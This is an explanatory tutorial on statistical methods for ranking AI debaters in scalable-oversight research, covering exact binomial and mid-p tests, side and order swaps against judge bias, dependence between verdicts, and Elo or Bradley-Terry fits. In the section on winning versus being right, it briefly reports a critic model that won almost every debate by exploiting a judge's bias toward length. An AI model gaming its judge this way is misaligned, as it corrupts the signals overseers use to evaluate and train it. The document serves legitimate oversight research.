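# Statistical tests for comparing AI debaters: exact binomial tests, Bradley-Terry likelihood-ratio tests and false discovery control

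## What a debate tournament measures and what the tests ask

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which answer to believe. AI safety researchers study debate as a way to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, a problem they call scalable oversight. A tournament among several models produces a table of wins, losses and ties. Statistical tests help researchers decide whether one debater really persuades the judge more often than another, or whether luck could easily have produced the same lead.

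Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between AI agents in *AI safety via debate*. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides who gave the most true and useful information. In their example about choosing a holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who knew none of this can follow a single line of argument to its end without considering everything that bears on the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues left experiments to determine where that holds.

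In many later experiments the judge has also been a language model, usually weaker than the debaters, standing in for a person overseeing a more capable system. The results are mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a short story that the judge could not see. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks and found that when the debaters had no private text to quote from, debate gave little or no gain over letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, the ones where the critic was better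 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker model judges sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

### Winning and being right

All of those percentages are judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Accuracy is the ultimate goal of debate, but most of these researchers also measure persuasiveness, which is how often a debater wins and the only thing a tournament table records.

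Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and debate is supposed to work on questions for which nobody has one. A win rate requires only the judge's decisions. Judge accuracy can also be high when the debate is useless. Current models often concede when they have to defend a false answer, and Khan and colleagues point out that a debater that always conceded on the wrong side would raise judge accuracy to 100%. The procedure would still be worthless on questions where the debaters did not know which side was wrong. Khan and colleagues recommend optimising debaters for ratings based on wins rather than for judge accuracy.

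The other reason is that a model trained through debate is rewarded for winning, so researchers need to know how accuracy changes as the win rate rises. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tracked both while training a small open model. Its chance of beating an average debater in their pool rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Khan and colleagues had already found that accuracy rose with the win rate when, without any training, the debater drafted several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend. The trend can reverse when a single model argues its case to the judge unopposed. In that setting, Khan and colleagues saw accuracy fall as the model became more persuasive.

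A debater can win without being right, even against an opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model in two roles, a generator that solves mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. A statistical test of that win record would have given overwhelming evidence, correctly, that the critic was better at persuading that judge. In a debate tournament, then, "A beats B" means only that this judge, on these questions, picks A's side more often than B's.

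### How earlier studies ranked debaters

Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision applied to their arguments. A matchup is all the debates between one pair of debaters, and 20 debaters form 190 possible matchups. Running all of them would have cost too much, so they used the Swiss system from chess. The debaters started in a rough order of strength. In each round, every debater faced the closest-ranked opponent it had not yet met. The winner of each matchup got a point, and the points set the order for the next round. The rule called for five rounds, but they stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative. By then they had run 40 matchups, each over 291 questions.

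Khan and colleagues then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The difference between two ratings determines the expected win rate. Equal ratings give 50%, a 100-point lead gives about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. The Bradley-Terry model, an older model of paired contests, uses the same curve. They chose the ratings that minimized the sum of squared differences between expected and observed win rates. This gives a sensible ranking but no p-value for the hypothesis that the debaters are all equal. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the ratings on many resampled versions of the data.

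The ratings also depended on who was judging. Two of the debaters were rated 139 points apart with model judges, but their results were very similar when Khan and colleagues tested them with human judges. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses a Swiss-style tournament with Elo ratings. Its judge model assigns each debater a log-probability in four versions of the debate, and the debater with the higher total wins the match.

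Arnesen and colleagues had fewer debaters, all versions of one model saved at different points in its training, so they could run a round robin, where every debater meets every other. They too converted the results into Elo ratings, and used these to compute each debater's chance of beating an average member of the group.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so both teams used a side swap, in which the debaters argue each question twice and exchange sides for the second debate. Arnesen and colleagues averaged the judge's confidence over the two debates and gave the win to the debater who scored above 50%. If a researcher uses only verdicts, each of which is one judge's decision on one transcript, the debaters will often win one debate each. The question is then usually treated as a single trial, the unit that a test counts, and recorded as a tie. A trial that one debater won is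 a decisive trial.

### Chance, in coin tosses

Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can watch two Go professionals play one game and guess which is better, because the winner is probably the stronger player. How confident we can be in such a guess depends on the number of games and the margin of victory. The ideas needed to calculate that confidence are easiest to see with a coin.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, usually that there is no effect. In this case, it is that the coin is fair. The equivalent in a debate tournament is the coin-flip null, the hypothesis that both debaters in a matchup are equally likely to win a decisive trial.

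The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Twenty tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. In 43,400 of them, either heads or tails comes up at least 15 times, so the p-value for 15 heads is 43,400 divided by 1,048,576, or 0.041. For 14 heads it is 0.115.

The significance level is the cut-off, by convention 0.05, at or below which a p-value leads the researcher to reject the null hypothesis. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist on distinguishing the level from the p-value, because the researcher should fix the level before seeing any data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. At a level of 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis after 15 heads in 20 tosses but not after 14.

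A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin 20 times and apply this rule, about 41 of them will announce that their coin is biased. (The figure is 41 and not 50 because heads come in whole numbers, and no cut-off lands exactly on 5%.)

Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false, and it depends on how far the truth is from that hypothesis. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a test will reject the hypothesis that it is fair 42% of the time with 20 tosses and 98% of the time with 100. A non-significant result from a short run is therefore poor evidence that a coin is fair, or that two debaters are equally good.

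A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For 15 heads in 20 tosses, it runs from 51% to 91%, so the coin might be almost fair or heavily biased towards heads. If many people toss coins and compute intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true chance of heads for the coin tossed. That doesn't mean the interval from 51% to 91% has a 95% probability of containing the true chance for this coin.

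Even trained people often get these definitions wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group. The classic mistake is to read a p-value of 0.041 as a 4.1% chance that the coin is fair. The calculation assumes a fair coin, so it can't give the probability that the coin is fair. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) also explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. A coin that gives 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses has a p-value below 0.0001, far smaller than the one for 15 heads in 20, yet its chance of heads may be only two percentage points above 50%.

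Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not only the null hypothesis. One such assumption is that the observations are independent. If a fair coin gives 8 heads in 10 tosses, the p-value is 0.11. If someone mistakenly records each toss twice, the record shows 16 heads in 20 and the p-value drops to 0.012, even though there were no new tosses. This mistake is more of a risk with debates than with coins, because it is easy to have a model judge read the same transcript again and count the second verdict as new data.

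### Three debaters and three questions

A small example tournament has three debaters, A, B and C. Each matchup has 40 decisive trials, meaning trials that did not end in a tie. A debater's decisive win rate is its wins divided by its decisive trials.

| Matchup | Wins | Decisive win rate of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 26 to 14 | 65% |
| A against C | 30 to 10 | 75% |
| B against C | 24 to 16 | 60% |

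A won 56 of its 80 decisive trials, B won 38 and C won 26. Whether these totals support a ranking depends on which of at least three different claims someone wants to make.

The only evidence on whether A beats B is their head-to-head record of 26 to 14. The exact binomial test uses the binomial distribution, without approximation, to calculate the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly.

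A test of whether the debaters differ at all uses all 120 trials together, with the null hypothesis that all three matchups are coin flips. The Bradley-Terry model gives each debater one strength and derives every matchup's win probability from the difference in strengths. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well two nested versions of the model explain the data, one with separate strengths and one with all strengths equal. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that at least two debaters differ, but it doesn't identify which two.

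When we test every matchup to find which ones show a difference, each test adds another chance of a false positive. If we test three fair coins with a 5% false positive rate for each, the chance of wrongly calling at least one biased is already 14%. In a round robin of 20 equally good debaters, which has 190 matchups, the same rate would produce 9.5 false positives on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values and compares them with rising thresholds to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. The share counts as zero when there are no rejections.

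In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used exact binomial tests, a Bradley-Terry comparison with a coin-flip null and a false discovery correction to analyze a tournament of four models. The models debated moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no answer key, so the researchers could not compute judge accuracy and measured persuasiveness instead.

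## When a coin flip is the right null hypothesis: side swaps, judge bias and repeated questions

The coin-flip null predicts that debater A wins half of its decisive trials against debater B. We would expect this if the judge picked winners at random, but also if the judge weighed the arguments carefully and found A and B equally persuasive. A win rate far from 50% is evidence against both explanations, but the test can't distinguish between them when the rate is close to 50%.

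The coin-flip null hypothesis can hold even when the judge doesn't decide at random, and real judges rarely do. In their 2025 tournament of four models, Carro and colleagues collected 24 verdicts on each question from debates in which both sides wrote simultaneously. On average, the judge gave 84.5% of the verdicts on a question to the same answer. A judge tossing a coin would have averaged about 58% (more than half, because 24 tosses seldom split evenly). When a judge favours particular answers this strongly, equally good debaters each win half the time only if the researcher divides the favoured answers evenly between them.

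### How a biased judge breaks the 50% prediction

Suppose A and B are equally persuasive and debate whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, one of the questions Carro and colleagues used. The judge leans towards yes and chooses it 80% of the time. If A always defends yes, A will win 80% of the debates, and anyone testing that rate against 50% will soon conclude that A is the better debater. If the debaters swap sides for half of the debates, A will win 80% of those defending yes and 20% of those defending no, an average of 50%.

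Judges can also favour a position in the transcript. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models each compared 1,200 pairs of texts in both orders. Reversing the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict in 50% of pairs, so the direction of the reversals is better evidence of bias than their frequency alone. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges chose the first text in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second text in both orders in only 4.2%. If they had chosen at random, the two figures would be about equal.

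The size of the bias depends on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected repeated verdicts from two judge models on each of 29 questions. One judge's majority verdict favoured the first text on 21 questions (p = 0.024), and the other's did so on 17 (p = 0.458). In the most extreme case, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, a model without chat training, always predicted the answer labelled A. If each debate were judged in both orders, such a judge would give every debater a win rate of exactly 50%.

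When each question is debated in only one speaking order, the effect of position is easy to confuse with differences between questions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. The debates covered only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. If participants had done better when the true side spoke first, it could have been because speaking first is an advantage or because those two stories were easier.

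An order swap, in which the judge rereads the same arguments with the other debater's text first, would have separated the two explanations. This works only if the debaters wrote simultaneously, because in a sequential debate the second speaker answers the first, and the exchange makes no sense in reverse. For their sequential debates, Carro and colleagues instead changed who opened, which required a new debate. The second speaker still had an advantage in most matchups.

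### Four verdicts, one trial

With both swaps, a matchup produces four verdicts on each question. The table shows A's chance of winning each one when A and B are equally persuasive, the judge favours yes at odds of 4 to 1, and the judge also favours the first text at odds of 3 to 2. (The example assumes that the two biases multiply the odds.)

| | A's text first | B's text first |
|---|---|---|
| A defends yes, B defends no | 86% | 73% |
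| A defends no, B defends yes | 27% | 14% |

The four chances average exactly 50%. Swapping sides alone isn't enough if A's text always comes first, because A then gets only the left-hand column, which averages 56.5%. In a large enough tournament, that excess over 50% will be statistically significant. Swapping sides and order together works, because 86% and 14% also average 50%, and it needs only half as many verdicts as using all four combinations.

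A researcher can also randomise the order of the debaters. In their nine-task study, Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debate than in the other formats they tried. Running each question in both orders made no significant difference to average judge accuracy and slightly reduced the variance, so they concluded that random order was sufficient. Random order also keeps the coin-flip null valid, because equally good debaters then have equal chances of winning. But the bias still adds noise to every verdict, whereas running a question in both orders cancels much of the bias within that question.

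Moving between the table's two rows requires a new debate with new arguments, while moving between columns gives the judge the same arguments in a different arrangement. Carro and colleagues average the verdicts into one result per question, which for A can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This result is the trial, and a test that counts wins treats it as a win for A if it is above 0.5, a loss if it is below 0.5 and a tie if it is exactly 0.5.

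Swaps ensure that equal debaters are each expected to win 50% of debates, but they don't recover the true size of a lead. Suppose A would win 67% of debates before an unbiased judge. With the judge in the table, A's four chances of winning are 92%, 84%, 43% and 25%, which average 61%. If the judge always chose yes, the average would be 50% however good A was. After swaps, a judge's bias therefore makes real differences harder to detect but doesn't create false ones.

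A and B can also average 50% against each other when their strengths differ, for example if A is better at moral dilemmas and B at predictions about technology. Khan and colleagues call one debater more persuasive if its average win rate is above one half, and they state that this assumes debaters perform equally well across all questions.

### Dependence in both directions

Counting all four verdicts on a question separately violates the binomial distribution's assumption of independent observations, because verdicts on the same question are not independent. The resulting p-value can be too small or too large.

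Suppose two equally good debaters, A and B, argue 100 questions, each judged once before and once after a side swap. On every question, the judge has a favourite answer that wins 80% of the time. A tends to win when defending the favourite and lose when defending the other answer, so A's two results are negatively correlated. A's number of wins per question has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is 64% of the 0.5 expected from two tosses of a fair coin and corresponds to a correlation of -0.36.

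Treating the 200 verdicts as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.5 percentage points for A's win rate, when the real one is 2.8. A test meant to give 5% false positives will then give only about 1.4%. Because the test is conservative, a significant result is safe, but the test will miss some real differences that a better analysis would find.

Repeated verdicts on one transcript have the opposite effect. If A's arguments happened to be good in that debate, they are still good when the judge reads them again. For m verdicts with a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent verdicts by a factor called the design effect:

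design effect = 1 + (m - 1)r

The formula comes from adding up the variances of the m verdicts and the covariances of their m(m - 1) ordered pairs. With m = 4 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so four verdicts carry as much information as about 2.1 independent ones (4/1.9).

Suppose a judge gives four such verdicts on each of 100 transcripts, and A wins 222 of the 400. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03. The standard error should be 1.38 times as large (the square root of 1.9), which raises the p-value to about 0.11. If the debaters are equal, the uncorrected test will produce false positives about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

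Collecting more verdicts can't overcome this, because the effective number of verdicts approaches 1/r as m grows. With r = 0.3, even a thousand readings of a transcript are worth only about 3.3 independent ones. Correlations measured on another task were higher. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, asking each model ten times whether a given response agreed with a reference answer. On a balanced set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Checking an answer against a reference is a different task from judging a debate, but these figures suggest that r = 0.3 may be too low.

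The problem also arises when different people read the same debate. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = 0.002). Their main test treats the 369 participants as independent, but the participants shared 68 dialogues, and about five people read each manipulated one. As a rough correction for five readers per dialogue, a correlation of 0.1 between their judgments would raise the p-value to about 0.01, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.04. The finding probably still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the original p-value implies.

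The full grid of four verdicts has both kinds of dependence. The two verdicts in a row come from the same debate and are usually positively correlated, with correlation w. Verdicts from different rows have correlation b, which is negative if the judge tends to favor one answer. If all the cross-row correlations are equal, the design effect for the four verdicts is 1 + w + 2b. With w = 0.6 and b = -0.1, it is 1.4, so treating the verdicts as independent overstates the evidence. With w = 0.3 and b = -0.3, it is 0.7, and the same analysis understates the evidence. These correlations are unknown before the tournament, so it is better to choose an analysis that works in both cases.

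### Analysing by question

The simplest solution is to count each question once, as a win, a loss or a tie. Its four verdicts then form a single observation, so dependence among them no longer matters. The drawback is that 4-0 and 3-1 results both count as one win.

A permutation test keeps that information. Suppose A's results on eight questions are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives A's margins: two of +0.5, four of +0.25, one of 0 and one of -0.25. They add up to +1.75. If A and B are equally persuasive, their names are interchangeable, so a margin of +0.25 was as likely as -0.25. Flipping the signs of the seven nonzero margins therefore gives 2^7 = 128 equally likely patterns. In 12 of them, the total is at least +1.75 or at most -1.75, so the two-sided p-value is 12/128, or 0.094.

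Treating the same data as 32 independent verdicts, of which A won 23, gives a p-value of 0.020. Reducing them to one trial for each of the eight questions gives six wins, one loss and one tie, with a p-value of 0.125. Only the first result is significant, and it relies on the false assumption that the verdicts are independent.

With hundreds of questions there are too many sign patterns to list, so a computer samples several thousand at random. The test doesn't need a formula for the correlations between verdicts on the same question, because flipping the question's sign flips them all together. If every margin is either zero or the same size, the permutation test becomes an exact binomial test on the questions with a nonzero margin. McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results works the same way, counting only the questions on which two methods disagree. Elasky and Nakasako used it on coding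 and reasoning problems to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge without an opponent. Their judges could declare both participants right or both wrong. Preliminary data suggested a bias towards calling both right, which swapping sides or positions cannot cancel.

Researchers can also bootstrap by question to get a 95% confidence interval for the win rate. They repeatedly draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the verdicts on each one, and recalculate the win rate. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated rates. Resampling individual verdicts would treat verdicts on the same question as independent. If every matchup in a tournament uses the same questions, each draw should apply to all matchups.

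Clustered standard errors give a similar answer by formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them when language models are tested on questions that come in related groups, or clusters. For a win rate, we score each verdict 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, then subtract the overall win rate. We add up these differences within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of verdicts. The standard error grows when verdicts in a cluster tend to agree, because their differences accumulate, and shrinks when they tend to oppose each other, as after a side swap with a loyal judge, because the differences cancel.

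The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, where the same mathematics problems appear in several languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. Debate questions may need the same correction. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions about one story, and Carro and colleagues sorted their scenarios into 34 groups by the moral principles in conflict. If a debater's performance depends on the story or the principle, that is the right cluster, and treating each question as independent will still overstate the evidence.

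Repeated sampling still helps if the researcher averages each question's repeats before testing. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. This is the design effect again, with r = 1/3. Beyond a few repeats, the money is better spent on new questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired questions and repeated samples.

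### What Kenton and colleagues tested

Carro and colleagues describe their statistical approach as similar to that of Kenton and colleagues, but the two teams tested different things. Kenton and colleagues used p-values to test whether a judge answered more questions correctly after a debate than after consultancy or with no help.

The study used a paired permutation test because every method had faced the same questions. If debate and consultancy were equally helpful, it would not matter which label went with which result on a given question. The computer swapped the labels at random 10,000 times and counted how often the accuracy difference was at least as large as the observed one. On tasks where the debaters had no private text, the judge GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). With 10,000 random swaps, a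 p-value can't go much below 1 in 10,000, so a result at that floor means only that the true p-value is very small.

In most of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked each question twice, with the answers in opposite order. Because the two results would be correlated, they averaged each pair before computing 95% confidence intervals, which made the question the unit of analysis.

In a separate comparison of debaters, they used 512 short debates among five debaters, with one opening argument per side. They fitted Elo ratings by maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable, because it worked better with small numbers of games than the squared-error fit of Khan and colleagues. They repeated the fit in 500 bootstrap runs to get intervals, which measure the uncertainty in each rating but don't test whether one debater beats another.

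### What one judge can establish

Carro and colleagues used a single judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the whole tournament, so the test treats only the questions as a sample. A significant result supports the claim that A would also persuade this judge more often than B on other questions of the same kind. It doesn't support the same claim about other judges, because data from one judge can't show how much judges vary.

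Swaps also cannot remove every bias of that one judge. They cancel a preference for an answer or a position because A and B take turns having the advantage. But a preference for A's writing style favors A in all four verdicts. It can't be distinguished from persuasiveness in the results, and in a sense it is part of what makes A persuasive to that judge.

Judge models may well prefer writing that resembles their own. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured a related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve judge-model pairings. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that a judge may favour its own family of models. Khan and colleagues looked for this bias in their tournament and found no clear sign of it. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four debaters in Carro and colleagues' tournament,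 was from the same family as the judge. Their data can't show how many of its wins, if any, were due to this bias.

Different judges are not independent either, which limits how much rerunning the tournament with other judges can show. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judge models from seven families made the same mistakes on 1,000 items. The errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. Pooling the verdicts of several judges as if they were extra trials would therefore repeat the mistake of counting one transcript many times. Reporting each judge's result separately is more informative, because readers can see whether A still leads when the judge comes from a different family.

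## The exact binomial test for one matchup

Once side swaps have made 50% the right prediction for equal debaters, and each question counts as one trial, testing a matchup is a matter of counting. The test leaves out ties, so n here is the number of decisive trials. If A wins each of them with probability p, independently of the rest, the probability that A wins exactly k is

P(k wins) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k)

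where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n - k)!) is the number of different orders in which k wins and n - k losses can occur. Under the coin-flip null, p is 1/2, every order is equally likely, and the formula shrinks to C(n, k) / 2^n.

Suppose A wins 9 trials out of 10. Ten trials have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of wins and losses. A loses exactly once in 10 of them and never loses in one, so 11 sequences are at least this good for A. By symmetry, another 11 are at least this good for B. The two-sided p-value counts both groups, so it is 22/1,024, or 0.021. If A wins only 8, each group also includes the C(10, 8) = 45 sequences in which that debater loses exactly twice. The p-value is then 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 112/1,024, or 0.109, so changing the result of one trial moves it from below the usual 0.05 threshold to above it.

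The same sum for the example tournament gives p = 0.081 for A's 26 to 14 against B, 0.002 for A's 30 to 10 against C, and 0.27 for B's 24 to 16 against C. Only A's lead over C is significant at the 0.05 level, even before correcting for the three tests.

A one-sided test counts only the outcomes that favour one named debater, which halves these p-values. A's lead over B would have p = 0.040 and be significant. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher decided before the debates to test only whether A is better. Testing in the leader's direction after seeing the score doubles the false positive rate.

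### What "exact" promises

Statisticians call the test exact because they calculate the p-value from the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. If the assumptions hold, the false positive rate can't exceed the chosen significance level, however few trials there are, but calling the test exact doesn't mean that they hold.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the resulting error can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. When they came from 10 templates, the intervals contained it 51% of the time. Those intervals used a normal approximation, but an exact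 calculation would also have counted 100 trials regardless of the number of templates, so it would not have corrected the error.

The test also assumes that under the null hypothesis A has a 50% chance of winning each trial. If A's chances differ between kinds of question but average 50% over a fixed mix, A's number of wins varies less than it would with coin tosses, so the test produces too few false positives. The same happens with side-swapped verdicts from a judge with a favourite answer.

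The decision to stop must not depend on the score. If a researcher tests after 10 trials and continues to 20 only if the first result is not significant, the chance of a false positive is 5.4%, and each further test increases it.

Software for two-sided tests needs a definition of "at least as extreme" that covers both directions, and Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, gives three. One doubles the smaller tail. Another adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. The third takes the smaller tail and adds the largest opposite tail that is no bigger. Under a null of 50%, the distribution is symmetric, so all three give the same p-value.

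The three definitions of a two-sided p-value can disagree when the null win rate is not 50%. Suppose an old version of A was known to win 70% of decisive trials against B, and a new version wins 10 out of 10. The upper tail is 0.7^10 = 0.028, and doubling it gives p = 0.056. The other two definitions instead add the probability of three wins or fewer, 0.011, to the upper tail, which gives p = 0.039. As Fay points out, the standard function in the statistics language R takes its p-value from the second definition and its confidence interval from the first. Here it would reject 70% at the 5% level but print a 95% interval, 69.2% to 100%, that contains 70%.

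### Why the true error rate is below 5%

Wins come in whole numbers, so a matchup can produce only a few different p-values. With 10 decisive trials, the nearest possible p-values on either side of the 0.05 cut-off are 0.021 and 0.109, so a test that rejects at 0.05 has a false positive rate of 2.1%.

| Decisive trials | Wins needed for p ≤ 0.05 | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 0% |
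| 6 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 11 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% |
| 40 | 27 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 61 | 3.5% |

With five decisive trials, no result can be significant at the 5% level, because p = 2/32 = 0.0625 even if one debater wins all five. A matchup with many questions can therefore be untestable if nearly all of them end in ties. The test's false positive rate also doesn't rise steadily towards 5% as decisive trials are added. It falls from 2.1% with 10 trials to 1.2% with 11, because a 9–2 result has p = 0.065 and just misses significance.

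### The mid-p variant

The gap between the exact test's false positive rate and the 5% limit reduces its power, and the mid-p value is an attempt to recover some of that power. It gives half weight to results exactly as extreme as the observed one. For a two-sided test of a 50% win rate, this means subtracting the probability of the observed win count from the exact p-value, unless the score is level. For 8 wins in 10, the mid-p value is 0.109 - 0.044 = 0.065. For A's 26 to 14 result against B, it is 0.081 - 0.021 = 0.060.

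The best-known case for the mid-p value comes from medicine. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) studied McNemar's test. Its exact version is the same calculation as the exact binomial test for a matchup, with subjects whose two results agree in place of ties. In one example, doctors examined 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The diagnosis changed for eight of them, seven for the worse and one for the better. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

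Fagerland and his colleagues then calculated false positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never rose above 3.7%, while the mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and never rose above 4.95%. Many of the scenarios had success rates close to 0 or 1, which pulls the averages down. They concluded that nobody should ever use the exact test.

The objection to mid-p is that it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. With exactly eight decisive trials, a mid-p test rejects at 7 to 1, and fair coins split at least that unevenly 7.0% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues never saw a rate above 5% because they fixed the number of pairs and let the number of disagreements vary, so the 7.0% at eight trials was averaged with 3.9% at nine and 2.1% at ten.

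Debate tournaments usually work the same way, with the researcher fixing the questions and chance deciding how many end in ties. The averaged rate therefore fairly describes the method's record over many tournaments. A sceptic can reply that this matchup had eight decisive trials, so the error rate for eight is the one that matters. Researchers can defend either position, but not computing both values and reporting the smaller. Carro and colleagues used the exact test, so any error from discreteness makes their matchup results more cautious.

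A randomized test can make the false positive rate exactly 5%. With 10 trials, it always rejects at 9 or 10 wins for either debater and rejects an 8 to 2 result with probability 0.32. But few people want to publish a finding that depended on a random number. An exact unconditional test avoids the randomness by using the ties as well. It gives a p-value of 0.035 for the children's airways, but it has to search every possible tie rate for the worst case. Fagerland and colleagues found that mid-p did almost as well with far less computation.

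### The normal approximation

Before computers, people approximated the binomial distribution with a normal curve, and many still do. The usual statistic is

z = (wins - losses) / √(wins + losses)

and a result is significant at the 0.05 level when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. A record of 8 to 2 gives 6/√10 = 1.90, and 26 to 14 gives 12/√40, which is also 1.90. The approximation therefore assigns both the same p-value of 0.058, although the exact values are 0.109 and 0.081.

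| Record | Exact | Mid-p | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 24 to 16 | 0.268 | 0.211 | 0.206 |
| 26 to 14 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 30 to 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |

A continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing, raises the approximate p-value to 0.114 for 8 to 2 and 0.082 for 26 to 14, closer to the exact test's values. The correction is still in use, for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies the corrected McNemar test to comparisons among 19 models. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is an approximation with the same main fault as the exact test, excessive caution.

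The choice between the exact test and the normal approximation can matter even on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Their scores differed by 0.46 percentage points, which gives p = 0.049 under the normal approximation and p = 0.054 under the exact test. These figures imply that the models differed on only about 550 questions, and the other 9,500 or so contributed nothing to either test. Still, conclusions shouldn't depend much on the difference between 0.049 and 0.054.

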